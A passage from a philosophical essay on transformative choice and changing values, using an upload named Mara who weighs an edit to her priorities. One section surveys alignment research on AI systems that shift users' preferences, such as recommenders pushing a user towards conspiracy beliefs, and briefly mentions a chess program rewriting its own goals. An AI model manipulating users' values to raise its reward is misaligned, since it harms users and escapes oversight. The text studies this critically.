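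Pettigrew's own answer, the matching intervals solution, compares a change in how much someone values one life with the difference in value she now sees between two lives. Suppose Mara can think of a life in which she keeps her friends and also proves great theorems, and she now rates it at 12, 7 points above her present life. If she judges that the edit would raise her opinion of the edited life by that same amount, the edited Mara must rate that life at 3 + 7 = 10. If she also judges that the edit would lower her opinion of the unedited life by as much as the gap between that life and one she now rates at 1, the edited Mara must rate the unedited life at 5 − 4 = 1. These two ratings fix the zero and the unit of the edited Mara's scale.

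He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make these judgments, and that may be true for a change like Aneri's. But someone who remembers having the old values and now has the new ones is best placed to make them, and Mara must decide before that person exists. The edited Mara may also misremember. Someone who finds old friends slightly dull could easily underestimate how large a gap of 7 points used to feel.

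Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising this problem for different selves of one person. He also cites Briggs for the more sceptical view that utilities can't be compared between selves at all, just as many economists think they can't be compared between people. On that view, it is neither true nor false that the edited Mara values her life at 10 rather than 20 on the present Mara's scale, so the threshold for a has no correct value and Mara has no way to average her two rankings.

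Randell attacks an earlier step, the use of gambles to measure utility. For a mountaineer, danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile, and a perfectly safe ascent would be a different experience. Randell thinks many transformative choices are similar. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and if she avoids this, her pride depends on the risk having been real. The standard method assumes that a chance of something is valuable only because of the thing itself, so it gets the value of such experiences wrong. This objection seems right about climbing, but it is less of a problem for an exactly specified edit, unless Mara partly wants to have dared to make it.

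Choices also reveal nothing about how a person values her past, because she can't change it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) makes this point about a consumer whom it treats as a series of selves, each with preferences about consumption over her whole life. She may regret not having saved more, but nothing she can buy today would show it. Similarly, no gamble offered to the edited Mara would reveal how she rated the years before the edit.

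### Describing the same choice in more detail

Pettigrew admits that his method can give different answers depending on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. He takes the objection from Matthias Hild, who raised it about groups, and illustrates it with the choice of whether to adopt a child called Sophie. He rates adopting her at 2 and not adopting at 1, and he expects to give the same ratings in five and ten years, so adopting wins by 2 to 1 whatever the weights.

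He then adds one detail, whether Sophie will be an introvert or an extrovert. At present he considers the two equally likely and doesn't mind which she is. After five years as her parent, he will be 75% confident of one or the other and will have grown attached to the temperament he thinks she has. He will rate being the parent of a child with that temperament at 6, and of a child with the other at −10. His overall rating for adopting will still be 2, since ¾ × 6 − ¼ × 10 = 2. After ten years, he may be certain of her temperament, and rate being the parent of a child with it at 2 and of a child with the other at 0. Or new evidence may have made him 75% confident of the opposite temperament, and his ratings may have swapped too.

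Averaging his ratings now, at five years and at ten, with equal weights, gives a score for each way things could go:

| What happens to his opinion of Sophie | Score for adopting | Pettigrew's credence | Credence if he is never certain of a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| It swings round | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| He becomes certain, and is right | 10/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| He becomes certain, and is wrong | −8/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
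| Expected score | | 0 | 2 |

With Pettigrew's credences, adopting scores 0 against 1 for not adopting, so the advice is now not to adopt.

But his credences seem to be a mistake. He assigns a one in three chance to becoming certain of something false about Sophie, yet he also says that his present credences are what he expects his later ones to be on average, which implies that he trusts his later credences. If he does, he should give no credence to becoming falsely certain, and adopting scores 2 again. More generally, the coarse and fine descriptions will always agree for someone who trusts her later credences, uses the same weights in every state, and has later selves who each know their own values.

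The problem remains when those conditions fail. Suppose a prospective parent's tastes will adapt to her child's actual temperament before she knows what it is. She now rates both kinds of child at 2. Later she will rate the kind she has at 6 and the other kind at −2. She will still think the two equally likely, so her overall rating for being a parent will be 2. With equal weights on present and future ratings, the coarse description gives an aggregate of (2 + 2)/2 = 2. The fine description gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4, because whichever child she has will be the kind she rates at 6. If she rates staying childless at 3 throughout, childlessness scores higher under the coarse description, but having the child scores higher under the fine one.

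Pettigrew's repair requires the chooser to describe the outcomes so fully that adding more detail wouldn't change the utilities of any of her past, present or possible future selves. This gives the parent a definite answer, which is to have the child. Mara would have to list everything she cares about now and everything the edited Mara would care about. The edited Mara might care a great deal whether a proof was elegant or merely correct, a difference the present Mara has barely noticed. The edit's specification could help the present Mara, but only if she could understand it.

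### Who sets the weights

The advice to Mara depends on *a*, and Pettigrew's theory of rationality hardly restricts it. Burri (2022) makes this her main complaint in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando can sign up to a pension scheme that will irrevocably give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that after he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether he should sign depends on how he weights his present and future selves, and rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. The theory therefore gives him little help in choosing, even though his choice can pass its test afterwards.

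Pettigrew discusses which weights are more reasonable, even if rationality doesn't require them. Following Derek Parfit, he thinks people may give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, character traits and values. Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one, so he can reasonably sign. Burri replies with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and deserve more weight for that reason. Pettigrew's theory allows this weighting too, so it gives little guidance on which to choose. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that decision theory can do much better.

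The edited Mara would have all of Mara's memories and most of her character, but different priorities. This partial closeness seems a good reason to give the edited Mara some weight, but it doesn't settle whether that weight should be more than 2/7.

Mara's wishes about her own values might also guide the weights, though an edit could change those wishes too. In a 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, David Strohmaier suggested that readers might want more than the three pages it gives to such higher-order preferences, especially since the book returns to them later.

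A version of Paul's complaint about authenticity, which she aimed at people who decide by statistics, also applies here. If Mara averages her present and future values, she treats her edited self as a third party whose interests she must balance against her own. She wanted to know what she should do with her life, but she ends up weighing two people's claims.

Pettigrew accepts a good deal of this when he considers giving every self the same weight. He borrows Peter Railton's point that utilitarianism's requirements can feel like "an alien set of demands". A person who gave equal weight to her self fifty years from now might not recognise herself in the result. In ethics, one can answer that morality is supposed to take people beyond their own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer can't be used to defend a theory of rational choice, so he gives the present self more weight.

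That makes the arbitration less one-sided but doesn't end it. A defender could add that people weigh their present interests against those of their future selves all the time, for instance when they pay into a pension. They do, but the pensioner, like Nagel's traveller to Italy, will have those future needs whatever they decide now. Pettigrew describes the weight a person owes her future selves as "something akin to a moral duty". Parents don't wrong the children they decide not to have, and it is similarly hard to see how Mara could owe this weight to a future self who will exist only if she chooses the change.

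### Paying twice

If Mara always gives most weight to whichever self is making the decision, her preferences will change as one self succeeds another, and someone could make money from those changes. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning Pettigrew prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little to get that ticket instead of a free one for *In the Heights*. By the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays a little more to swap, so he has paid twice for a ticket he could have had for free.

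Suppose Mara has decided to have the edit, and the company that runs her hardware asks how she wants to spend her time afterwards. By default, every evening will be free for mathematics. Before the edit, she pays a small fee to reserve one evening a week for her friends. After it, she pays another small fee to cancel the reservation. She has then paid twice for the same evenings she would have had by paying nothing.

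Many economists regard this kind of vulnerability as proof of irrationality. Arif Ahmed uses it against Parfit's proposal to discount future selves by how weakly one is connected to them. Such connections fade quickly at first and slowly later, so an hour's delay makes a large difference when a reward is a minute away but hardly any when it is a year away. Someone who discounts this way may prefer the larger and slightly later of two rewards while both are a year off, then switch to the smaller when it is about to arrive, and a trader can charge her for the switch.

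Mara could avoid this by fixing her weights for life. But Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix them is to make them equal, which leads back to the alienation he wants to avoid. Instead, he denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. Paying twice for nothing is a bad choice, but having changing preferences isn't a choice, and most people never meet anyone who makes the pair of offers needed to exploit them. No other set of preferences would always serve a person better, either. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved money with this friend. But if the friend had let him choose only once, in the morning, he would have taken the ticket that was worse by his actual preferences that morning.

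This seems right as a point about rationality, but an upload would have more reason to worry than a theatregoer. The company that runs Mara's hardware might know both sets of values and the exact time of the edit, and could easily arrange the offers. Her best protection is to foresee that the edited Mara will cancel the evenings. She then has no reason to pay for them, unless she can make the booking impossible to cancel.

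### Stronger feelings, longer lives and more copies

Pettigrew's examples are all human beings, whose feelings have a limited range and who live one life of a few decades. An upload might have none of these limits. Under his arithmetic, edited selves could then have an overwhelming share of the decision, though he does not make this argument himself.

The simplest way is through stronger feelings, as with the nudged parent, whose later enthusiasm could prevail under almost any fixed weights. If an editor raised the edited Mara's rating of her life from 10 to 100, the present Mara could refuse only by giving herself about 98% of the weight. The edited life needn't feel better for this to happen. *Preference Change* uses Daniel Kahneman's distinction between decision utility (the weight an outcome has in a person's choices) and experienced utility (how good or bad it feels). Pettigrew's utilities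 measure how strongly a person desires something, so an editor could raise the edited Mara's rating just by making her desperate to go on living as she does.

Length of life can have the same effect. Suppose Mara has lived for forty years with her present values and gives every year of her life equal weight. If she lives for more than sixteen years after the edit, those years will make up more than 2/7 of the total. If she expects to run for a thousand years after the edit, her first forty years will have less than 4% of the weight.

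An upload's speed would matter if she counted time as she experienced it. If Mara ran a hundred times faster after the edit, she would live through sixteen years in about two months, so an edited life that was brief in calendar time could outweigh everything before it. If she counted calendar time instead, her speed would make no difference, but it seems odd to give a month in which she lived eight years the same weight as a month in which she lived one month.

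Copying can change the result. Suppose Mara gives her present self three times the weight of any later self. With one edited Mara, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the edited life scores 4.75. The unedited life scores 5, so she should decline. If the editor makes two edited copies and each counts as a later self, the weights are 3/5 and 2/5. The edited life then scores 5.8 and she should accept, even though it is no better for anyone living it. Copying the unedited Mara wouldn't offset this, because the scores being averaged would all be 5.

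Mara could prevent some of this by fixing the total weight of all her later selves. If that total were 1/4, neither copying nor long life would help the edited side. But the edited life would still win at any rating above 11, and her later selves would get the same total weight whether they lived for a thousand years or an afternoon. The zero-one rule would stop an editor from winning by raising the rating, since no rating could go above 1, but it would also make Michael's ice cream more valuable whenever he thought of a new torture. Parfit's idea might do better. Making the edited self more fanatical would gain nothing if her weight fell at least as fast as the strength of her desires rose. But stronger desires alone don't have to reduce her memories or her resemblance to the present Mara very much, so weighting by closeness wouldn't guarantee a large enough fall.

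### Reward functions that change

The same problem arises in work on AI systems that affect what their users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that developers usually model a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, which scores each thing the system might do. They replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the system's actions move the person from one to another. If no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, they call the problem normatively ambiguous. Mara's choice is normatively ambiguous because declining is best by one set of her values and accepting by the other.

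Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. He starts out hating the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later exposure at 100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, it should expose him in every round, as long as there are more than two. Over ten rounds, the total is 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks implicitly do this sum. The same sum led the hedonistic chess program to rewrite its own goals.

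Scoring everything by Bob's initial values would protect him here, but by the same rule, if he had started out believing conspiracy theories, the system should keep him believing them forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that kept to his initial values would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

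They compare eight standards, including some of their own, one of which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Every standard either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system's best option is often to do nothing. They suggest that there may be no single definition of the best action when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

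Carroll and colleagues also notice that the influence can start to look desirable if they tell a different story about Bob with the same numbers. The same is true of Mara, whose 5, 3, 1 and 10 could equally describe a man who dreads fatherhood and would come to adore his children, or a woman considering Paul's lobotomy. Most people would judge these two cases very differently. Aggregation can reflect that difference only through the weights, so whoever sets them must already have judged the change.

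Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use Paul and Pettigrew to argue that AI assistants shouldn't hold people to their current values. In their model, each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values and pulls her back towards it. If the estimate updates slowly, it mostly reflects what she used to care about. As the social environment changes, people with strongly aligned assistants can get stuck with values that no longer suit it. They may not notice, because they still trust an assistant that agrees with them.

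The model gives a plausible account of how people could get stuck. But Tomašev and colleagues overstate the philosophical work when they say it independently establishes the case against freezing preferences. Paul allows that a person may turn down a transformative experience to stay who she is. Under Pettigrew's theory, Mara can also keep her values if she gives her present self more than 5/7 of the weight, which his account of rationality permits.

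## Arguments that neither set of values can settle the choice

Averaging Mara's present and later values makes sense only if at least one set has authority over the choice. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that for some decisions neither set is enough to settle the choice. She compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory works well for middle-sized decisions, but it can't help someone taking one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets, who has no reason to prefer any of them and simply picks. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it also fails for a few very big personal decisions, and she calls making one of these "opting".

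### Opting, converting and drifting

A case of opting has four features:

- It changes the core of the chooser's beliefs and values, and does so fairly abruptly.
- She can't go back, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things, and believes that she has a real choice between at least two options.
- The option she rejects goes on mattering to her. Most people could tell their life story without listing every job they turned down, but someone who has opted may measure her life against the one she didn't choose.

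Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who could become a concert pianist or a physicist. Accidents and wars may change people just as much, but nobody opts for them.

Mara's edit has the first three features, at least while she has only one attempt and no saved copy. Whether it has the fourth is less certain. If she declines, she may well spend years wondering about the mathematics. If she accepts, she will remember her friends, but the edit will have removed much of what would make her dwell on them.

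A convert also changes her life, but she feels she has no choice, and afterwards she sees her old life as wrong or even wicked. Changing one's religion isn't always converting in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were Jewish, became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, which is closer to an ordinary decision or to opting. Someone who drifts makes a series of decisions without noticing that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites a report that many lawbreakers drift into crime without deciding on a criminal life at any single stage.

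These labels describe how a person sees her decision, so two of them could apply to the same edit. Mara would be opting when she ordered it. The edited Mara, who rates the old life at 1, might remember it as a conversion and say that she was always going to choose mathematics. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that people sometimes find an open choice so hard to face that, before they decide, they work on their own feelings until one option seems inevitable. So if Mara became certain that she had to have the edit, she should ask whether she had found a reason or only wanted to escape the difficulty of choosing.

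### The basis that the choice replaces

Whether an action is rational depends on the person's beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls their "rationality base". Opting, unlike an ordinary choice, replaces this base with another.

Ullmann-Margalit argues that opting changes more than a few preferences. It changes how a person forms her credences and utilities: what she notices, how she sorts it, and what she treats as evidence. This change is deeper than a change in particular credences and utilities, which happens all the time and whose effects on the rest decision theorists can often work out. The most general principles of rationality, such as maximising expected utility, can stay the same. Ullmann-Margalit compares the change to the moment when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces.

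Mara's table shows only the change in her utilities. The edit might also change what she notices, and even a complete list of changes in her utilities could leave that out. A message from a friend that now looks to her like the start of a pleasant evening might look like an interruption after the edit. Still, Ullmann-Margalit goes too far when she says that the chooser can't know what her new rationality base will consist of. Mara knows a good deal about hers, and so did the man in Ullmann-Margalit's own best example.

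*Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. Eventually he had a child, became boring as he had predicted, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person didn't want New Person's preferences, but New Person approves of having them. When she considers whether he chose correctly, she asks who wants to know, and on whose behalf anyone could answer. Old Person would call the choice a mistake, New Person wouldn't, and there is no third person to consult.

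The later essay adds another argument, which Ben-Menahem (2020) sets out and criticises in *Changing one's mind*. People always give reasons within some framework, so they can't give reasons for the framework itself. For example, nobody can use moral reasons to justify the choice to be moral. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people choose their most basic standards freely, without reasons.

Ben-Menahem answers that this argument treats a person's values like the axioms of geometry, which support every theorem but have no support within the system. Real values are much less orderly, and people can revise them as scientists revise theories, when they lead to unacceptable results. Newton, for example, knew that the mass that resists a push always matches the mass that gravity acts on, but he considered this a coincidence. About 250 years later, Einstein took the puzzle seriously and used it to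 overturn Newton's picture of space and time.

A person can find the same kind of problem among her own values. Suppose Mara values honesty and realises that she has been pretending for years to enjoy her evenings with her friends. Her existing values then give her a reason to change something. But such reasons support only changes that solve a problem. If her friendships and her principles don't conflict, the edit isn't a revision in Ben-Menahem's sense.

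### Irrational, or only left open

Ullmann-Margalit doubts that there is a rational way to opt, but she doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because something can be done irrationally only if there is a rational way to do it. She points out that "rational" can mean the best possible, reasonable, or merely not mad, and her argument is about the first. She thinks people can often act reasonably by turning a big decision into several smaller, reversible ones. When a decision can't be divided this way, she leaves the question open, and Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* describes it as still open.

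Even this modest conclusion may be too strong. Chang (2015) argues in *Transformative Choices* that ordinary theories of rational choice can handle changing values. The simplest way is for the chooser to follow their present preferences, which may already reflect what they expect to want later.

Mara's present values give her reasons now, even though she is about to lose those values. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. He has a basis for this decision even though his desires are about to change. The edited Mara's desires, unlike Ulysses's later ones, wouldn't be mad. That makes it harder to say that her present values should prevail, but they still give her reasons.

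I think Ullmann-Margalit's argument proves less than she hoped. It shows that neither self could convince the other from her own starting point. To show that Mara has no rational answer when she chooses, we would also have to assume that a rational answer must be one both selves could accept. Most choices people regret would fail that test, including many that were sensible when they made them.

### If the edited person is someone else

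Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman tries to settle such a disagreement by denying that both selves are his. He is a young socialist who wants to give the fortune he will inherit to the peasants. Because he may lose his ideals by then, he makes a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it. He tells her that if he does lose his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

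As Chang reports, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects that this puts his wife in an impossible position. Her husband may one day be a rich conservative who asks for his money back, and she will then have to wrong either the man he has become or the young man she made the promise to.

If the older man is someone else, the young nobleman is also giving away a stranger's fortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about dementia. If the illness has made someone a different person, the instructions her earlier self left about her care are like instructions from somebody else. The nobleman has to treat the older man as himself when he signs away the money, and as someone else when the older man objects. He could say that nobody is entitled to such a fortune, but then his argument would be about justice and wouldn't need the claim about identity.

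Some philosophers describe transformation in general as one person replacing another, partly because they think people can't imagine their transformed selves from the inside. A childless person can imagine her present self holding a baby, but Paul thinks she can't imagine being the parent she would become. This reason seems weak, because few adults can imagine from the inside being themselves at two, yet they were once those children.

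Crone (2020), in *Personal identity, transformative experiences, and the future self*, traces some of the confusion to two meanings of the word "identity". It can mean someone's core personality, as when we say that a man lost his identity when he retired. It can also mean being the same person over time, as when we ask whether the man in the street is the Peter we knew at school. Peter may have lost his identity in the first sense and still be Peter. A big change of personality therefore doesn't show that someone has ceased to exist, unless there is a separate argument that people can't survive such changes.

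Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, uses a similar distinction to challenge self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a transformed person is metaphysically the same person but has a different practical identity, which consists of things like core preferences, goals and a way of approaching the world. Chan thinks self-interest follows practical identity. Her example is Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever should try to believe in God because he might gain infinite happiness. If faith would give him a new practical identity, the happiness would go to the believer, and the unbeliever who made the bet would get nothing he had reason to want for himself.

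In that case, Mara could survive the edit and still not benefit from it. A rough calculation, which isn't Chan's, shows how much this could matter. Suppose both selves' ratings are on one scale, and Mara counts the edited self's good fortune as her own only in proportion to how much of her practical identity remains. The unedited life is worth 5 to her. The edited life is worth 10 multiplied by the proportion that remains, so self-interest favours the edit only if more than half of her practical identity remains.

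She probably could not measure this. The edit would leave most of her character alone, but being a loyal friend may be a large part of what she means by "me", and in experiments people have treated moral traits as especially central to the self. Practical identity also changes in everyone who lives long enough. Self-interested concern for one's future self more plausibly weakens by degrees than ends completely with any large change. If it ended completely, a twenty-year-old who expected to become a very different pensioner would have no selfish reason to save.

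If the edited Mara is someone else in Chan's sense, Mara may still accept the edit, but she must do it for that person's sake or for the sake of mathematics, not for her own future happiness. She may also want to lower the 3 she gives the edited life, because that number may include pleasure she had expected to enjoy herself. The argument from identity therefore gives her later values less authority than her current ones and strengthens the case for declining.

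### Acting on a present identity

McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, bases a method of choosing on practical identity, which consists of the values, roles and commitments that a person endorses. These give the person reasons to act. Someone who values being a good friend has a reason to miss a football match and sit with a friend whose mother has died, however unpleasant the evening will be.

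His main example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her. But she knows she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go. The method wouldn't help someone who wanted to become a soldier just to find out what a battle is like, because that person isn't trying to live up to anything they value.

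One objection is that going to Syria may change Julia's practical identity too. McQueen replies that this matters only to people who choose based on what the future will be like for them, whereas Julia wants her decision to reflect what she values now. This is a good answer to Paul's worry about unknown experiences, but a poor one to the older nobleman, who can easily imagine poverty and complains that a young man's values have left him in it.

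Before the edit, McQueen's method points fairly clearly against Mara making it. A loyal friend has a reason to stay in touch with her friends, and presumably also a reason not to make herself less loyal. Mara also loves mathematics, but that doesn't commit her to loving it more. McQueen also thinks people should often be able to justify such choices to those they affect. "To find out what it would be like" is a bad answer to a husband who asks why you married him. "I wanted to do more mathematics" is a better answer to Mara's friends, but they could fairly ask why she had to care less about them to do it.

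This still means judging the edit by her present values, with roles and commitments in place of utilities. It has the same weakness, since a committed segregationist also has a practical identity.

When someone's identity gives her reasons for both options, McQueen allows her to decide by considering how resilient she is. A person who usually makes the best of things can more safely take a chance. An upload might be tempted to make herself more resilient first. She would then cope better with the life she chose even if the choice was a mistake, but she might take longer to notice the mistake.

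### Objective value

If some ways of living are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, Mara could try to find out which life is better and ignore both rows of her table. Chang appeals to objective value in this way to argue against Paul. One of her examples is Mike May, who had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Even if he couldn't know what seeing would be like, he could expect it to bring him closer to his wife and children and make him less dependent on others. Chang concludes that he could put a rough value on being sighted. Likewise, she says, a prospective parent can know that having a child will be better than being skinned alive.

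A rough value for an experience is useful only if it is precise enough to separate the options. Comparisons with torture don't show that it is, because prospective parents aren't choosing between having a child and being tortured. May's options were close enough in value to make his choice difficult. He had broken downhill skiing records for blind people, and after the operation to restore his sight he struggled to recognise a Coke can.

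Objective value helps with some edits. Most people who believe in it would say that friendship and mathematics are worth caring about and that counting kitchen tiles isn't, which rules out the tile-counting edit, however delighted the edited person would be. But it doesn't settle whether a lifetime of good proofs makes up for letting several old friendships fade. Antti Kauppinen's advice to build on past efforts would favour the friendships, because Mara has been looking after them since school, but then her history, rather than objective value, would decide between two objectively good lives.

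Pettigrew considers a stronger idea, that there is one true utility function and that a person's values are her best guess at it. Mara's two rows would then be two estimates of the same function, and she would only have to work out which was more reliable. But the edit itself causes the edited Mara's approval, so her 10 is very weak evidence about the true function. Mara would have to rely mostly on her current estimate, and would probably decline the edit after all.

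There may also be no such function. If many ways of valuing things are legitimate, as Pettigrew thinks, objective value rules out the worst options but leaves many others permissible.

Chang mentions a related possibility, a "master" utility function belonging to an ideal self who knows every relevant fact about the person's present and future. This self could rank Mara's two sets of preferences for her. But knowing every fact may not be enough to decide what to care about. Even if Mara and her edited self both knew all the facts, Mara could still put her friends first and her edited self could still put proofs first. Unless knowing the facts gave them the same priorities, she would have to choose between two ideal selves, which is the original problem again.

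### Values that a person grasps only in part

Agnes Callard starts with someone who can't yet see clearly what is good about the thing she is pursuing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of a student who signs up for a music appreciation class. The student must care a little about classical music to have signed up, but she doesn't fully grasp its value and is taking the class to learn. Callard calls such a person's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and directed at something good that the person understands only dimly. She calls the process of acting on these reasons "aspiration".

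On this view, neither Old Person nor New Person has to overrule the other, because she works her way from one set of values to the other over a long period. Callard thinks becoming a parent is often like this. A couple says "let's go for it" in the middle of months or years of thinking and learning about children. Aspiration also has a direction, which curiosity lacks, because the music student has glimpsed something in music that she has never glimpsed in kitchen tiles.

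I don't think an instant edit could count as aspiration on its own. The student comes to love the music by hearing more in it, and if there is nothing more to hear, she will probably get bored and leave. The edit would skip the process by which Mara could find out whether there is more to mathematics, so she would end up loving it just as much even if it was shallower than she had thought.

An edit might still be a late step in an aspiration. Suppose Mara has studied mathematics in the evenings for years but keeps giving up on hard problems because her attention wanders. An edit that steadied her attention would serve an aim she had formed through her own work. An edit that made her better at seeing structure would be even more like the music class, because she would still have to come to value the mathematics herself.

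The edit would also make Mara care less about her friends, and her glimpse of what is good in mathematics gives her no reason to want that. People sometimes neglect their families for music, but they don't take a music class in order to lose interest in their families. To aspire to that change, Mara would need to see something good in the detachment itself, such as no longer depending on her friends' approval. If she doesn't, she should ask for a different edit.

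Callard's account therefore helps before the edit, because it explains why Mara can reasonably start working towards something she doesn't yet understand. But it doesn't give her a way to weigh that reason against the 2 points by which she now prefers her present life. She may also find out only after the edit whether she had glimpsed a real value or had just liked the idea of being a mathematician.

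### Reasons that commitment creates

Chang's own proposal is for choices that the usual kinds of reasons can't settle. She points out that in most of the standard examples, something that happens after the choice, such as seeing for the first time or living with a child, transforms the person. She is more interested in cases where the choosing itself changes the person.

Her theory relies on the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her test is to improve one of them slightly. If having a child and staying childless were equally good for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny would make having the child the better option. For many people it wouldn't, which shows that the options weren't equal. Tossing a coin would also be a good way to choose between equal options, but it seems a strange way to decide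 whether to become a parent.

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing herself to something it offers. If having a child and remaining childless are on a par for her, she can commit to the bond between parent and child. That bond then counts for more, and she becomes someone who has most reason to have a child. The same can happen with smaller choices. If a beach holiday and a mountain holiday are on a par and she commits to the beach, she becomes a little more of a beach person.

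Most theories of rational choice deny that choosing something can create a reason for it. If it could, a gangster could give himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang avoids this problem by allowing a commitment to settle a choice only when the other reasons have not. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice for her.

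In Mara's table, each set of values has a clear winner, so there is nothing for a commitment to settle. If the two lives are on a par, it must be because of something else, such as what is good about friendship and about mathematics. Suppose they are, and that a year of free computing wouldn't make the edited life the better one. Mara's present values and the edited Mara's values then reflect different reasonable commitments. This seems to me the best explanation of why neither of them appears to be making a mistake.

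But Mara committed herself to her friends long ago, and on Chang's theory that commitment already gives her extra reasons to keep them. To accept the edit, she would first have to take back the commitment. If she could do so whenever she liked, it is hard to see how it ever bound her, but if she could never do so, she would be stuck with whatever she happened to commit to when she was young.

It also matters whether Mara commits herself to mathematics before she orders the edit. If she does, the change in her reasons begins with something she has done. If she orders the edit on a whim and it makes her a devoted mathematician, then in Chang's terms the devotion has happened to her. She could make it her own by committing herself later, but she would do so with feelings a technician had given her.

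Before the edit, Mara can learn from Chang when to stop looking for a deciding reason, and that she must not commit herself to the worse option. She can't learn which way to commit. It also isn't always obvious what someone has already committed to. Chang describes a man who thinks of himself as a carefree bachelor, though he would give his life for the partner he has lived with for decades. *Big Decisions* quotes a short poem in which Piet Hein advises people like him to toss a coin and notice, while it is still in the air, which side they are hoping for.

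## What trial copies, undoing and small steps would change

So far we have assumed that Mara gets one attempt at the edit and can't test it first or undo it. A real upload could probably edit a copy of herself and see how the copy got on, save her present state and return to it later, or change her values a little at a time. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't do the first two. Philosophers who write about transformative choice mostly have humans in mind, so the arguments below about copies and saved states are largely inferences from what they say about people.

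### An edited copy as a witness

Suppose a technician copies Mara, edits the copy and leaves Mara unchanged. A year later, Mara asks the copy how her life is going.

The copy gives Mara much better evidence than a stranger could, because she couldn't be sure that other edited uploads were enough like her. On the day of the edit, the copy belonged to every group that Mara did and had the same memories, friends and habits. If their lives now differ, the edit is a likely reason. A copy could also be the first to try values that no human being has ever held. That would help answer Blackford, who wants people to hesitate over radical enhancement partly because nobody has gone first.

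Mara can work out what a trial is worth from her initial credences. These were 0.2 that the edited life is worth 8 by her present values, 0.6 that it is worth 3 and 0.2 that it is worth −2, so without a trial she declines and keeps her 5. Suppose she could learn which of the three is true from a perfectly reliable trial. She would accept the edit if she learned that the edited life is worth 8, and otherwise decline and keep her 5. Before the trial, she can therefore expect 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6. The trial is worth 0.6 points to her, and she should refuse it if its drawbacks, including any concern she has for the copy's welfare, outweigh that gain.

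A real trial would be less reliable, partly because Mara would still be around. Chalmers imagines uploading a man called Dave without destroying his brain, which leaves two conscious beings. He finds it natural that the biological Dave keeps Dave's friends and possessions. By the same reasoning, Mara would keep her friends. The copy could neglect them without leaving anyone alone on a bad night, because they could still call Mara. The trial would therefore not test the part of the edit that worries Mara most.

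Running the copy faster would bring her report sooner but make this worse. At a hundred times normal speed, a half-hour call with a friend would feel like fifty hours to her. She would probably stop phoning friends, whatever her values were.

A second copy, unedited but living under the same conditions, would help to separate the effects of the edit from the effects of being a copy. Several edited copies would give Mara a better sample, since one might by luck find a beautiful problem in her first month and another might spend the year stuck. But each would be a person, and their number alone wouldn't be a reason to side with them.

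The copy judges her life by her new values, however good the conditions are. If she tells Mara that it is a 10, that number belongs in the bottom row of the table, and the edit would have produced her approval whether or not it was a good idea. Like Agar's pod people, she may also want to recruit Mara, because she now cares a great deal about mathematics and a second full-time mathematician would get more of it done.

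Mara can avoid some of this by asking for facts and scoring them herself. For example, she could ask how often the copy spoke to her friends and what the copy did when one of them was ill.

She could also question a copy whose values had been changed back. The technician would edit the copy, let her live as a mathematician for a year, and then restore her old values but leave her memories of that year. This copy would have lived the edited life and would judge it by Mara's present values. The copy would remember finding an old friend slightly dull, which Mara can't imagine.

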